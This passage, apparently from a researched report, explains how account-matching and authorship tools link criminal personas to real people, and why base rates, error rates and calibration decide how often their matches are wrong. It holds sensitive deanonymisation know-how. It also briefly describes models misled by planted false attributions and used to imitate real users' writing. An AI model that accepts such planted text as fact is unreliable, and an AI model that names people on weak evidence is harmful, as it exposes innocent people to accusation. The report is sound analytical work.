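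The classifier confused members who sold similar goods, such as stolen card details, because their listings looked alike. Removing the listings was a large part of the changes that raised accuracy by 10 to 15%. A tool that is supposed to ignore subject matter can therefore mistake two people who sell the same thing for one author.

More recent work uses language models. For a doctoral thesis, *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning*, Saxena (2026) trained one on 272,696 advertisements, dating from 2012 to 2018, by 3,896 vendors on three darknet markets, which are hidden sites that sell drugs and other illegal goods. The model identified the writers of advertisements it hadn't been trained on with an F1 score of 0.91 (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1). On two smaller markets with new vendors, the score fell to 0.74. The correct answer for a new vendor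 was "others", so some of the errors were presumably new vendors' advertisements that the model attributed to vendors in its training data. Saxena also used two standard tools to show which words had led the model to its answer, but they highlighted different words in the same advertisement, so an accused vendor might get two different explanations for the match.

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) combines stylometry with a language model. The model receives counts of style features along with the texts, because its judgments of style tend to be imprecise without them.

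Language models also make style a weaker clue, because they can write the posts. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) describes a bot that joined discussions on two forums, BlackHatWorld and Dread. When the researchers plotted messages by style, the bot's were mixed in with other users', and they concluded that its style was indistinguishable from a regular user's. The plot is limited evidence because it reduces many dimensions to two, which could hide differences. The two style models they used also gave very different average similarities between the bot and the users on Dread, 0.73 and 0.23. A score of 0.73 therefore means little unless we know how that model usually scores unrelated users.

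If two vendors use the same AI system to write their advertisements, the style they share may come from the system. A sudden change of style can still be useful. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes a tool that looks for abrupt shifts in an account's writing, which may mean that the owner has sold the account or handed it to a bot. An investigator who finds such a shift should be cautious about attributing later posts to the original owner.

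### Handles, infrastructure and habits

Investigators often begin with an online name. In June 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) reported the security firm Check Point's finding that the administrator of the ransomware group The Gentlemen uses the handle Zeta88 on Russian-language crime forums and was previously known as Hastalamue. The finding links two personas but does not identify a person.

Many people use similar usernames on different sites, but Afroz and colleagues point out that usernames are a poor guide to identity when users are trying to hide, as they often are on crime forums. Vendors on darknet markets also have a reason to copy a familiar name. Saxena compared pairs of vendors with similar-looking names and found that only 24% had advertisements with a similarity of 0.7 or more. The advertisements of "houseofdank" and "houseofdank2.0" scored 0.98. Those of "aussieimportpills"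 and "aussieimportpillsv2" scored −0.26, which suggests a copycat. The vendors "fence" and "tinsel" had very similar advertisements despite their dissimilar names.

Nobody knows which of these pairs are really aliases, so the thesis gives no error rate for finding them. A vendor might have rewritten their own advertisements, or a copycat might have copied the text along with the name. In the training data, Saxena also counted accounts whose names differed only in capital letters as one vendor, so if an impostor registered a known name, the model may have learned the impostor's style as the vendor's own. Saxena advises investigators to use the similarities as a starting point for their own work and strongly discourages using them as evidence in an investigation or prosecution.

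Some tools match accounts by distinctive details that people leave online. *A Methodology For Large-Scale Identification of Related Accounts in Underground Forums* (2021) applied this approach to more than 1.1 million accounts on 15 forums, using unusual content and personal details in the posts. It describes the accounts it groups as likely to belong to the same actor or group. This does not mean that one person runs them all, since members of a gang may share contact details or reuse one another's sales text.

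Shared devices and connections can look like stronger evidence than they are. One of the forums that Afroz and colleagues studied tried to detect members with several accounts by storing a cookie, a small file, on each visitor's device and sending a warning when the same device logged into more than one account. The detector produced 400 groups containing 1,692 accounts, and the largest group had 466. The researchers suspected that it also flagged people who had shared a computer or used the same proxy, a server that passes on many people's traffic. It would also miss anyone who used a separate device for each account. The detector accurately recorded shared cookies, but moderators who took every warning to mean that one person had several accounts would have wrongly accused some members.

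Tools can also match accounts by timing, comparing when they are active or how their behaviour changes over months. *Invisible Trails?* (2026) lists behaviour, profile details and network connections as the three main kinds of matching signal, and cites a study that matched users by behaviour with an F1 score of about 0.90. Timing is harder to use on crime forums. Afroz and colleagues could not rely on it because their leaked databases often covered different periods. Overlapping posting hours may show only that two people live in the same time zone and work in the evenings.

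Analysts of break-ins compare TTPs, an attacker's habits, such as how they get in, which tools they install and how they take the data out. A language model can read an incident report and list these habits, much as Lermen's pipeline lists a user's hobbies. This usually links a break-in to a cluster or a group, and seldom shows who owns a particular account. Attackers also copy one another's habits and buy the same tools, so a long list of common techniques may be weaker evidence than one unusual mistake that two intrusions share.

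Research on Telegram, the messaging service where many criminals now trade, has concentrated on finding criminal channels and groups. *TeleHunt* (2026) compares ways of doing this, but does not try to work out which accounts belong to the same person. The strongest results for language models therefore come from tests on programmers and film fans, while the measured error rates on crime forums come from older methods. For ethical reasons, Lermen and colleagues did not run their agent on Hacker News or Reddit users who were really pseudonymous, so their results can't show how well it would work on someone like kestrel_9.

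### What cheaper matching changes

The four-step pipeline is cheap because it uses expensive models sparingly. In the LinkedIn test, the embedding search cut 89,000 candidates to 100 at very little cost, a fast model picked one of them, and only that candidate and the account being matched went to the stronger model. The web-searching agent costs more, but all the researchers' experiments with it cost less than $2,000 in total.

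The Netflix-style method, which the agent greatly outperformed, is older software. The agent's advantage over a skilled investigator is its price, which now makes it practical to investigate a whole forum. L33tCrew, one of the German forums in the 2014 study, had 9,528 active members when its database leaked. At $1 to $4 each, an agent could try to identify all of them for roughly $10,000 to $38,000. If it named the wrong person as often as it did on Hacker News, about 7% of the time, it would misidentify around 700 members.

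Checking matches has not become easier as quickly as making them. Lermen and colleagues read the transcripts themselves to decide which of the 11 scientists their agent had correctly identified, and Afroz and colleagues analysed accounts by hand to confirm at least ten new pairs on one forum. A police unit or platform that buys a matching tool without hiring people to check its matches will have hundreds of names and no practical way to tell which are wrong.

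## Working out how likely a match is to be right

An investigator with hundreds of unchecked names can at least estimate how many of them are wrong. Recall and the two error rates describe how the tool performs when a tester already knows the truth. The investigator knows only that the tool matched Dana's account to kestrel_9, and the likelihood that Dana is kestrel_9 also depends on the base rate.

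### Bayes' rule and the precision formula

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a base rate with evidence. It is simplest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 1 to 4.

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the link is true than if it is false. Suppose the investigator knows that one of 1,000 security testers is kestrel_9, but has no idea which. The odds for each of them are 1 to 999. Then a clue turns up that is 100 times more probable if Dana, one of the testers, is kestrel_9 than if she isn't. Her odds rise to 100 to 999, which raises the probability from 0.1% to about 9%, so the link is still probably false.

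For a tool that picks one account from a pool, Lermen and colleagues derive a formula that covers both kinds of wrong match, those where the right account is in the pool and those where it isn't:

precision = πR / (πR + πF + (1 − π)I)

Here π is the base rate, the share of queries that have a true match. R is recall, F is the false match rate and I is the false positive identification rate. The top of the fraction is the share of queries that end in a correct match, and the bottom is the share that end in any match. Testers measure R and F only on queries with a true match, and I only on queries without one. They can therefore measure the three rates once and calculate precision for any base rate.

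### One persona, then a million accounts

Suppose the investigator thinks that 30% of sellers like kestrel_9 have an account on the developer site. The tool finds 45% of true links. It returns a wrong account in 5% of the searches where a right one exists, and in 5% of the searches where none does. In 1,000 such searches:

- 300 sellers have an account on the site. The tool finds 135 of them and names the wrong person for 15.
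- 700 sellers have no account. The tool names somebody anyway for 35.

The tool has returned 185 matches, of which 135 are correct, so its precision is 73%. Most of the wrong matches come from searches that had no correct match. If a vendor had tested the tool only on sellers who had accounts, the tool's precision would have been 90%.

Now suppose the developer site reverses the search. It has a list of wanted personas and runs a tool on each of its one million accounts to see whether the owner is on the list. Fifty of them are. This tool finds half of the true links and wrongly matches only one in 1,000 of the other accounts, a rate fifty times lower than in the first search. It still produces about 1,000 wrong matches and 25 correct ones, so its precision is 2.4%. This calculation leaves out F, which could add at most 25 more wrong matches. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The odds for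 any one account start at 1 to 20,000, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.001, or 500, and the odds after a match are 1 to 40.

The second tool is better on every measure, but nearly all its matches are wrong because of the queries it was given. The first search used only personas that somebody had a reason to look for, while the second used a million account holders, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the list. The direction and breadth of a search therefore matter as much as the quality of the tool.

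For 90% of the screening matches to be right, the tool could wrongly match no more than about three accounts in a million. Alternatively, the site could screen fewer accounts. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives a formula for how many people a system can screen before its flags become unreliable. With this tool and these 50 links, the limit for 90% precision is about 2,800 accounts. The same tool would reach that precision if the site could use other evidence to narrow the million accounts down to 2,800 without losing any of the 50.

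Wrong matches multiply even faster when an investigator compares every account with every other, for example to find people who run several. *The rarity of DNA profiles* (2007) makes this point about a match in an Arizona database of 65,000 DNA profiles. The match is less surprising because the database contains more than two billion possible pairs. L33tCrew, a German crime forum with 9,528 active members, has about 45 million pairs, so a tool that wrongly linked one pair in a million would produce about 45 wrong matches.

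The operator can raise the cut-off to compensate for a low base rate. Lermen and colleagues calculated that one version of their tool could keep 90% precision and still find about 9% of true links, even if only one query in 10,000 had a true match. To estimate I, they ran the tool on 5,000 Reddit profiles that had no match in the pool. The tool must have returned nothing for all 5,000, since even one wrong match would have put I at 0.02% and precision at 33% at best. But a tool that makes one such mistake in 10,000 queries would also get through 5,000 without a mistake more often than not, and its precision at that base rate would be about 8%. Confirming the 90% figure would take a much larger test.

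### Estimating a base rate that nobody knows

The 30% in the first search was an assumption, and in a real case the investigator would have to estimate it. They could start with the number of accounts that a platform has already removed. In 2025 the code-hosting platform GitLab banned 131 accounts that were distributing malicious projects and that it attributed to North Korean state operators. GitLab (2026) reports more than 50 million registered users, so the banned accounts amount to about one in 380,000.

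This figure could be too high or too low. GitLab found the accounts through its own detection and users' reports, so it must have missed some, especially as the operators were making more use of private, invite-only projects. Many registered users may also have stopped using the site, which would make the rate among active accounts higher. But 131 is the total for the year, and a screen run on a single day would cover only the accounts live that day. The count also includes any accounts GitLab misattributed. It is a count of accounts rather than people, and GitLab found one North Korean worker who controlled 21 personas.

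An analyst can deal with this by using a range. Suppose the true number is between 131 and 13,100, meaning GitLab missed up to 99 of every 100 accounts. If GitLab ran the screening tool from the previous example on all 50 million users, it would get about 50,000 wrong matches and between 65 and 6,550 correct ones, so precision would be between 0.1% and 12%. Even at the high end, the great majority of the people flagged would be innocent, so a match alone is not enough reason to ban anyone.

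The base rate also depends on which population the analyst counts. Pindrop, which sells deepfake detection technology, analysed remote hiring and linked one in 343 job applicants to North Korea, according to Biometric Update's *Github reveals how North Korean hackers create synthetic identities to infiltrate businesses* (the headline gets GitLab's name wrong). That is more than a thousand times GitLab's rate. If the screening tool flagged one of these applicants, the match would have about a 59% chance of being right. One in 343 is only a rough guide, because Pindrop has a commercial interest in a high number and relied on its own methods to identify the applicants. But it is a far better starting point for an employer than a rate for everyone who has ever opened a GitLab account.

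For kestrel_9, the investigator needs the share of forum sellers who also use the developer site. Police have identified some sellers by other means, such as arrests and seized servers, and the investigator could count how many of them had an account on the site. This would probably overestimate the share, because people who get caught may have been more careless about leaving traces under their own names.

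Lermen and colleagues note that the base rate is typically unknown in practice, and calculate results across its whole range. An investigator can do the same with a sensitivity table, which shows how much the answer changes with the assumptions. This table gives the precision for different values of π and I, with R kept at 45% and F at 5%, as in the search for kestrel_9.

| Share of sellers with an account (π) | I = 1% | I = 5% | I = 10% |
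|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 76% | 47% | 32% |
| 30% | 86% | 73% | 61% |
| 60% | 89% | 84% | 79% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

When I is 5%, a match is more likely to be wrong than right if fewer than one seller in nine has an account. An investigator who doesn't know whether the true share is 30% or 60% may still be fairly confident that it is above one in nine. The table also shows where more research would help. If π is at least 60%, better estimates of either number hardly change the answer, but at 10% the investigator needs to know I quite precisely.

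These are averages, and the person named may not be average. Pollanen imagines a system that checks 100,000 innocent people in each of two neighbourhoods for 100 suspicious signs and flags anyone with three or more. Each sign turns up by chance in 0.5% of people in the first neighbourhood and 2% in the second, because the second is more heavily watched. The system flags about 1,400 people in the first and 32,300 in the second, so a fourfold difference in how often each sign appears produces a 23-fold difference in false alarms. This is a mathematical model, and nobody has measured the effect for account-matching tools. But security testers regularly write about break-ins, often on public accounts, so a tool that looks for people who resemble hackers probably has a much higher false positive rate for them than for the site's other users. If so, Dana's match deserves less confidence than the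 table suggests.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

In the screening example, the site's tool wrongly matches only one innocent account in 1,000, but Dana, whom it has matched, still has about a 97.6% chance of being innocent. Concluding that Dana has only a one-in-1,000 chance of being innocent is an easy mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the probability of a match if the person is innocent with the probability that the person is innocent given a match.

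The match is still useful, even though nearly all the others are wrong. It raised the odds from 1:20,000 to 1:40, which is a good reason to look at more evidence if the investigator can do so without harming the 40 or so innocent people the tool flags for every correct match.

A similar error can arise when a tool explains its match by listing what two profiles have in common. Pollanen describes a system that checks people for 1,000 traits, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. An innocent person's chance of matching 15 traits chosen in advance is about one in 30 decillion (3 followed by 34 zeros). But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. Pollanen's calculation treats the traits as independent. If some tend to occur together, as living in a cold place and following ice hockey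 do, the system will raise more false alarms.

A language model that compares two long posting histories can check for hundreds of possible similarities. If it reports that Dana and kestrel_9 share a login system, a sport and a complaint about winter, the investigator needs to know how many other traits it could have reported, and how many pairs of strangers would share at least three of them.

### Does a larger search weaken a match?

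Forensic scientists have spent decades on a version of this problem. Police usually have some reason to suspect a person before they compare that person's DNA with a sample from the crime scene. If one person in a million would match by chance, the likelihood ratio of a match is a million. Experts disagree about how strong a match is as evidence when police had no suspect and found the person by searching a database.

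Pawitan (2021), in *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories*, uses a card trick to explain one side of the debate over database searches. A magician sets one card aside, face down, and asks you to name any card. You say the ten of diamonds, and the card is the ten of diamonds. This is impressive, but it wouldn't be if the magician had searched the deck for the ten of diamonds and held it up. In 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended on similar grounds that experts divide the likelihood ratio by the size of the database. With a database of 14 million convicted felons, that would remove most of the weight of a match.

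The other side argues that a search strengthens the case against the matching person because it also rules other people out. Biedermann, Vuille and Taroni (2012), in *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings*, call this the prevalent and best-supported view, although some professional bodies' recommendations diverge from it. They start from an imaginary island where everyone is equally likely to have left the stain. Suppose such an island has 101 people and the stain's DNA profile is one that 1% of people have. If police test one islander and get a match, the probability that this is the right person is 50%, because they would expect one of the other 100 to match as well. If a database then shows that 50 of the others don't match, the probability rises to 67%. If it rules out all 100, the matching islander must have left the stain.

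*DNA database matches* (2020) treats the mathematics as settled, since the odds that the match is right are the same whichever ratio an expert reports. Each ratio goes with different starting odds. Suppose the profile has a one-in-a-million chance of matching an innocent person, the database holds 100,000 people, and there is a 50% chance that the culprit is among them.

- With the divided ratio, the question is whether the culprit is in the database at all. The starting odds are even and the ratio is a million divided by 100,000, so the odds after the match are 10 to 1.
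- With the undivided ratio, the question is whether the culprit is this particular person. Before the search, that person had a 0.0005% chance of being the culprit, against 50% for everyone outside the database, which is odds of 1 to 100,000. Multiplying by a million again gives 10 to 1.

The serious mistake is to combine the even odds from the first calculation with the million from the second, which gives odds of a million to one. An investigator could make the same mistake with Dana by assuming that the seller is probably on the developer site and then treating the match as though she had been a suspect from the start.

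Whether a bigger database helps depends on whom it adds. According to *Forensic identification* (2012), doubling a database makes a unique match more trustworthy only if it more than doubles the odds that the culprit is in it. Adding many unlikely people mostly adds chances of a coincidental match. An investigator who moves from a forum for security specialists to a site with a million developers should therefore ask how much more likely the larger site is to include the seller. Pawitan gives the extreme case of a database of newborn babies, which can't contain the culprit, so any match must be false however rare the profile.

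Pollanen argues that each side of the DNA dispute is right under different conditions. A standard DNA profile has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching a random person, so a search of a million people will almost never produce a coincidental match, and the size of the database hardly matters. A system that flags people for sharing enough traits may produce hundreds of false matches in the same population, so the size matters a great deal. The two sides' methods give the same odds, so Pollanen's argument is better read as an account of when a careless choice of starting odds does harm. The one-in-a-trillion figure also covers only coincidental matches. *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified* (1996), which compared suspects found by a search with suspects found in other ways, set aside handling and laboratory errors but warned that in practice someone has to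 consider them.

The argument that a search strengthens a match applies poorly to online accounts because it assumes that the test always recognises the true source, so that everyone who fails to match is ruled out. The tool in the kestrel_9 search misses more than half of true links. If the island's DNA test recognised the true source only 45% of the time, the first person to match would have a 31% probability of being the source, and testing 50 other islanders without a match would raise that only to 37%.

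Many account search tools return only the best candidate, which may not be the only good match. Dana may have scored far above the other 999,999 accounts or barely above a dozen other security testers, and the output would look the same. The 2008 Netflix method checked for this by comparing the best score with the second best. An investigator can make the same comparison by asking for the runners-up and their scores.

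## Testing a tool's error rate and its confidence scores

The precision formula requires measured values for recall, the false match rate and the false positive identification rate, and a single accuracy figure can't replace them.

### Building the test

The tester needs cases with known answers, which are scarce because the people an investigator most wants to find have hidden their identities. Lermen and colleagues created test cases by hiding known links and splitting people's histories in half. If a tester removes too little identifying information, the tool only has to look up a name. They deleted personal web addresses, social media handles and the names of code repositories, but kept employers, hobbies and the names of colleagues. For the halves separated by a year, they used only people with at least three years of activity and 100 comments on each side, so the results are weak evidence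 of how well a tool would identify a seller who has posted a dozen adverts.

A language model may also have learned the answer in training, for example from the page where someone linked the two accounts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, avoided this by using texts that the models couldn't have seen. They gave each model a single text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. One set was 15,136 unpublished, anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. The researchers also found that testing software can reveal the answer. In an early run, a model attributing a text quoted the email address of its author, whose account was running the test.

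Next, the tester adds people who have no match, as Lermen and colleagues did with 5,000 Reddit users. Without such people, a tool that always names somebody can look accurate. Desai and colleagues told the models to give their best answer even when unsure, and Claude Fable 5.2 named an author for 93% of the texts. On the public texts, only 27% of its answers were right.

The tester then chooses a cut-off using one set of cases, fixes it, and measures the errors on another set. If the tester uses the same cases for both, the cut-off will fit peculiarities of those cases and the tool will look more accurate than it is.

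The results should include counts as well as percentages. Lermen and colleagues' web-searching agent had a precision of 90% both on Hacker News users and on Reddit users who had asked for career advice. It returned 251 names on Hacker News, so its true precision is probably between 86% and 93%. It returned only ten on Reddit, so its true precision could be from about 60% to 98%.

### No errors in 5,000 searches

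The size of the test matters most when true matches are rare. Lermen and colleagues give a figure of 9% recall at 90% precision when one query in 10,000 has a match. That figure holds only if the tool made no mistakes on the 5,000 people in the test who had no match. They published the result as a curve, without error counts. The calculation that follows is not in their paper, but it uses only their formula and test size.

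When a tester sees no errors in *n* independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. (If the rate were 3/*n*, a run of *n* trials without an error would happen about one time in 20.) For 5,000 trials, this upper limit is 0.06%. Suppose an investigator runs ten million searches and one in 10,000 has a true match:

- 1,000 searches have a true match, and the tool finds 90 of them.
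- 9,999,000 have none, and at a rate of 0.06% the tool names somebody in about 6,000 of them.

Precision would then be about 1.5%. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a tool with 90% precision from one with precision this low. For 90% precision, the tool could return no more than ten wrong matches alongside the 90 correct ones, or about one wrong match per million searches. Showing directly that the error rate is that low would take about three million error-free searches on people without a match, 600 times as many as Lermen and colleagues ran.

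The worst case is not the most likely one. If they set the cut-off just high enough to exclude all 5,000 people, the next person without a match would have, on average, about a one-in-5,000 chance of scoring above it, and precision would be about 4%.

As matches become rarer, the recall curve levels off at about 9%. The formula produces a plateau whenever the measured false positive identification rate is zero, because the base rate then cancels out. It would give the same 9% if one query in a billion had a match. The plateau therefore probably reflects the limits of the test rather than how the tool would perform.

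Lermen and colleagues warn that the measure varies a lot when matches are this rare, and that accurate estimates would take many expensive reruns. They present the wider conclusion as a conjecture. Their test supports the more modest claim that, at the same recall, precision is 90% if at least about one query in 18 has a match, assuming the tool makes no mistakes on the people who have one.

A tester could instead run the tool on real queries and check only the names it returns. If 29 in a row were correct, the tester could be 95% confident that precision is at least 90%. This takes far less checking but nearly as many searches. If one query in 10,000 had a match, the tool would return one correct name for every 111,000 queries, so collecting 29 would again take about three million queries.

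### Whether the error rates carry over

Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests probably overstate recall, because real targets reveal less about themselves. But they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real targets, because there is no reason to expect a well-calibrated tool to guess wrongly more often about the average internet user than about the people in their tests.

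This argument is reasonable for someone who just posts less, since the tool has less evidence and should give lower scores and abstain more often. Their own agent gives the argument only mixed support. It named the wrong person for 7% of the Hacker News users, 3% of the career-advice group and 20% of the Reddit academics, so the error rate doesn't look like a fixed property of the tool. However, there were only 25 academics, so some of the difference may be chance, and the agent had no adjustable cut-off.

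A seller on a crime forum also differs from the average user in wanting to mislead. Hiding their home town makes a correct match less likely, and claiming to live in Dana's town makes a wrong one more likely. Language models are easy to mislead in this way. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) had two low-cost models read reports of cyberattacks and list the groups, software flaws and techniques involved. Qian then added one false sentence to each of 45 reports, blaming the attack on another organisation. One model accepted the false attribution in 73% of the reports and the other in 96%.

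A seller could also imitate a particular person. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write Reddit comments in the style of real users, giving it only the username and the forum, and then asked it who had written them. It attributed at least one imitation to the real user for 74 of the 166 users whom it had extensive knowledge of and had identified from real comments. The same model wrote and judged the comments, so another tool might not misattribute them.

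Models also do badly when asked to spot deception directly. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 general and security-specialised models, including GPT-5, and found F1 scores of 0.29 to 0.68 for detecting false flags. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

Dana resembles a hacker without anyone trying to frame her. Meng and colleagues found that models treated common tools, such as Mimikatz, as evidence of a particular attacker. Mimikatz extracts passwords from Windows computers, and security testers use it too, so a model that makes this mistake about groups could make it about Dana. Few of the 5,000 Reddit users without a match would have looked much like kestrel_9, because they were ordinary people with ordinary hobbies.

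The evaluator should therefore repeat the test on people who resemble the target, in this case pairs made up of a security tester and a data thief who are known to be different people. Court records could supply some of the thieves, and security testers could volunteer. Another set could use personas written by people whose job is to fool the tool. An evaluator might collect only a few hundred such pairs. Testing 300 pairs without an error would show only that the error rate is below about 1%, but that limit would apply to people like Dana.

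### Checking a confidence score

A tester can use the same cases to check whether the tool's confidence scores match how often it is right. The usual method is a reliability diagram. The tester sorts the returned matches into bands by stated confidence, then plots the share of correct matches in each band against that confidence. If the tool is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If 60% of the matches in the 85% band were correct, the point falls below the diagonal and the tool is overconfident.

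The Brier score reduces calibration and accuracy to one number:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a tool's stated confidence in a match and the outcome, which is 1 if the match was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. A wrong match at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the total before averaging, while one at 60% adds 0.36. A low score can be misleading when true links are rare. If one pair in 10,000 is a true link, a tool that gives every pair a probability of zero scores 0.0001 without finding any links. Another common measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across confidence bands, weighted by the number of predictions in each band.

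Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a vendor tests a tool on equal numbers of true and false pairs, and 90% of the pairs that score "90%" are true. That score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. On a forum where one pair in 100 is a true link, the odds rise from 1:99 to 9:99, so the same score means a probability of about 8%. The vendor's reliability diagram is accurate for the test population but not for the forum.

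Forensic scientists can avoid this by having a tool report a likelihood ratio, which leaves the base rate to whoever uses the result. To validate the tool, they run it on many pairs from the same source and many from different sources. If its ratios are sound, a ratio of about 100 should turn up 100 times as often among the same-source pairs. They summarise the errors with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

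Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-source pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-source pairs]

LR is the ratio the tool reported for each pair. A tool that always reports 1, which is no evidence either way, has a Cllr of 1, and a useful tool scores lower. Confident mistakes raise Cllr much more than tentative ones. If Dana and kestrel_9 are different people, a ratio of 2 adds about 1.6 to the total for different-source pairs, and a ratio of 1,000 adds about 10.

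### What language models' confidence is worth

Many tools get their confidence score by prompting a language model to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Desai and colleagues compared six models' estimates with their actual accuracy on recent stories, papers, reviews and Reddit comments.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Answers that were right | Right when confidence was 25% or more | Wrong at 80% or more, as a share of all answers |
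|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% | 86.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.9% | 16.9% | 76.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0% | 16.7% | 52.8% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3% | 14.8% | 52.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% | 52.2% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.8% | 5.4% | 7.4% | 5.1% |

The Claude models were underconfident and DeepSeek's model was very overconfident. A confidence cut-off of 25% would give good results with one model and almost useless results with another, so a tester has to set the cut-off separately for each model.

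Desai and colleagues conclude that the strongest model's confident answers would be right almost every time, but that depends on the scale of the search. If an investigator ran Claude Fable 5.2 on one text from each of 10,000 similar authors and kept every answer with at least 25% confidence, about 335 of the names would be wrong. With a threshold of 80%, about 30 would be wrong.

Other studies found confidence less useful. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) looked at six leading models that misjudged writers' ages. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so a score mostly reflected which model had produced it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) does report a strong relationship between confidence and accuracy, especially for models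 that reason before answering, but confidence changed too little with the difficulty of the task. When an answer only had to be within 20 years of the truth, models were 80.5% confident on average and right 92.0% of the time.

Results on threat intelligence are worse. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested three models on 350 reports and found them inconsistent and overconfident. Giving the models examples or further training helped only partly. Qian tested newer models on 315 full-length reports. The models typically stated a confidence of 80% to 90% or more, but only 5% to 32% of their entries were correct. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model run for comparison, was about as badly calibrated.

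The scoring was strict, counting only the main groups, flaws and techniques in each attack. About a fifth of the errors were relevant entries missing from the answer key, but about two-thirds were things mentioned in the report only as background, and only about 1% had no basis in the text. If an incident report names an earlier group for comparison, a model may list that group as the attacker with high confidence.

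Qian also asked the models the same question five times and counted how often each entry appeared. This worked better than asking for a confidence score. The 30% of entries that recurred most were at least ten percentage points more accurate than the full list, for both low-cost models and every type of entry. But 11 of the top 13 entries in the ranking of attacker groups were wrong. Repetition didn't expose planted false information either, because a model misled by it once tends to be misled every time. Qian concludes that people can use confidence to choose which results to check first, but not as a substitute for checking.

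Desai and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5.2 five times on 1,240 Reddit comments. Overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but the model gave the same answer all five times for only 404 comments. An investigator could sensibly discard names that change from run to run, although only 310 of the 404 consistent answers, or about 77%, were right.

Some tools use words instead of percentages, and a tester can measure those too. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, had the model Claude Haiku read 44,588 social media posts written by AI agents and flag any that revealed private information about the agent's owner. The instructions defined "high" confidence as certain and "medium" as probable but uncertain. Two of the researchers then checked 600 flagged posts by hand:

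- Of 376 high-confidence flags, 331 were right, or 88%.
- Of 224 medium-confidence flags, 132 were right, or 59%.

The confidence labels separated better flags from worse ones, but flags labelled "certain" were still wrong about one time in eight. The main analysis used only the high-confidence flags. The task was spotting disclosures, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to account matching. A platform could still use the same method by checking a few hundred of its own tool's matches and giving staff the measured error rate for each label.

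### Who gets named by mistake

An average error rate can hide large differences between people. Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, tested five models that compare writing by embedding it. For each of 25,000 Reddit users, each model ranked 111,396 candidates by how similar their writing was to the user's. If the rankings were random, each candidate would appear in the top ten two or three times. Under one model, one candidate appeared about 117 times. An investigator who looked into everyone in the top ten would repeatedly suspect that person of writing other people's posts.

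More accurate models were not reliably fairer. The most accurate model on Reddit put the right author in the top eight 82% of the time, but it also put 54 people in the top ten more than five times as often as expected, compared with three people for the least accurate model. Almost nobody would appear that often by chance.

The people most at risk of misattribution had embeddings near the average of all the candidates. Their writing was a little like everyone's, so they ranked fairly high whoever the real author was. On Reddit, the models tended to be better at recognising the work of people far from the average. The researchers did not look at age, sex or other personal characteristics, so they don't know which groups are near the average. They warn that random ranking is an imperfect benchmark, since a good model should rank people who write alike close together.

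When a model names people from memory, the risk may fall on different people. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in a forum over a year, and 2% of comments by users with none. It identified the writers of 79% of comments in a forum for C++ programmers and 13% in one about anthropology. A model can deliberately name only people it remembers, so its wrong answers probably also fall mostly on prolific users. If Dana has written thousands of posts about software, a model is more likely to recognise her writing, and probably also more likely to name her as the author of someone else's.

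A test should report error rates for the groups a search will affect, such as security testers and people writing in a second language. It should also report how often the tool wrongly names the person it misidentifies most, because an average won't show this.

### Changes after the test

A test's results apply to the version of the tool that was tested. Claude Fable 5.2 came out less than two months after Claude Opus 5.5, and in Desai and colleagues' tests it identified 31% of the Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5. With the cut-off at 25%, the share of right answers rose from 76% to 87%. A vendor that switched models without retesting wouldn't know whether its tool had improved.

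The prompt and the way the model is accessed also matter. Desai and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5.2 on the same 500 Reddit comments with two prompts and through two routes, Anthropic's API and its coding tool, Claude Code.

| Prompt and route | Comments for which the model named someone | Names that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt, programming interface | 480 | 38% |
| Short prompt, programming interface | 296 | 53% |
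| Detailed prompt, Claude Code | 291 | 50% |
| Short prompt, Claude Code | 34 | 65% |

The model often refused when it ran through Claude Code, most often because a wrong name could cause harm. If a vendor tested with the short prompt and then sold a product that used the detailed one, the product would have much lower precision than the tested version. On users Claude Fable 5.2 had only slight knowledge of, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest.

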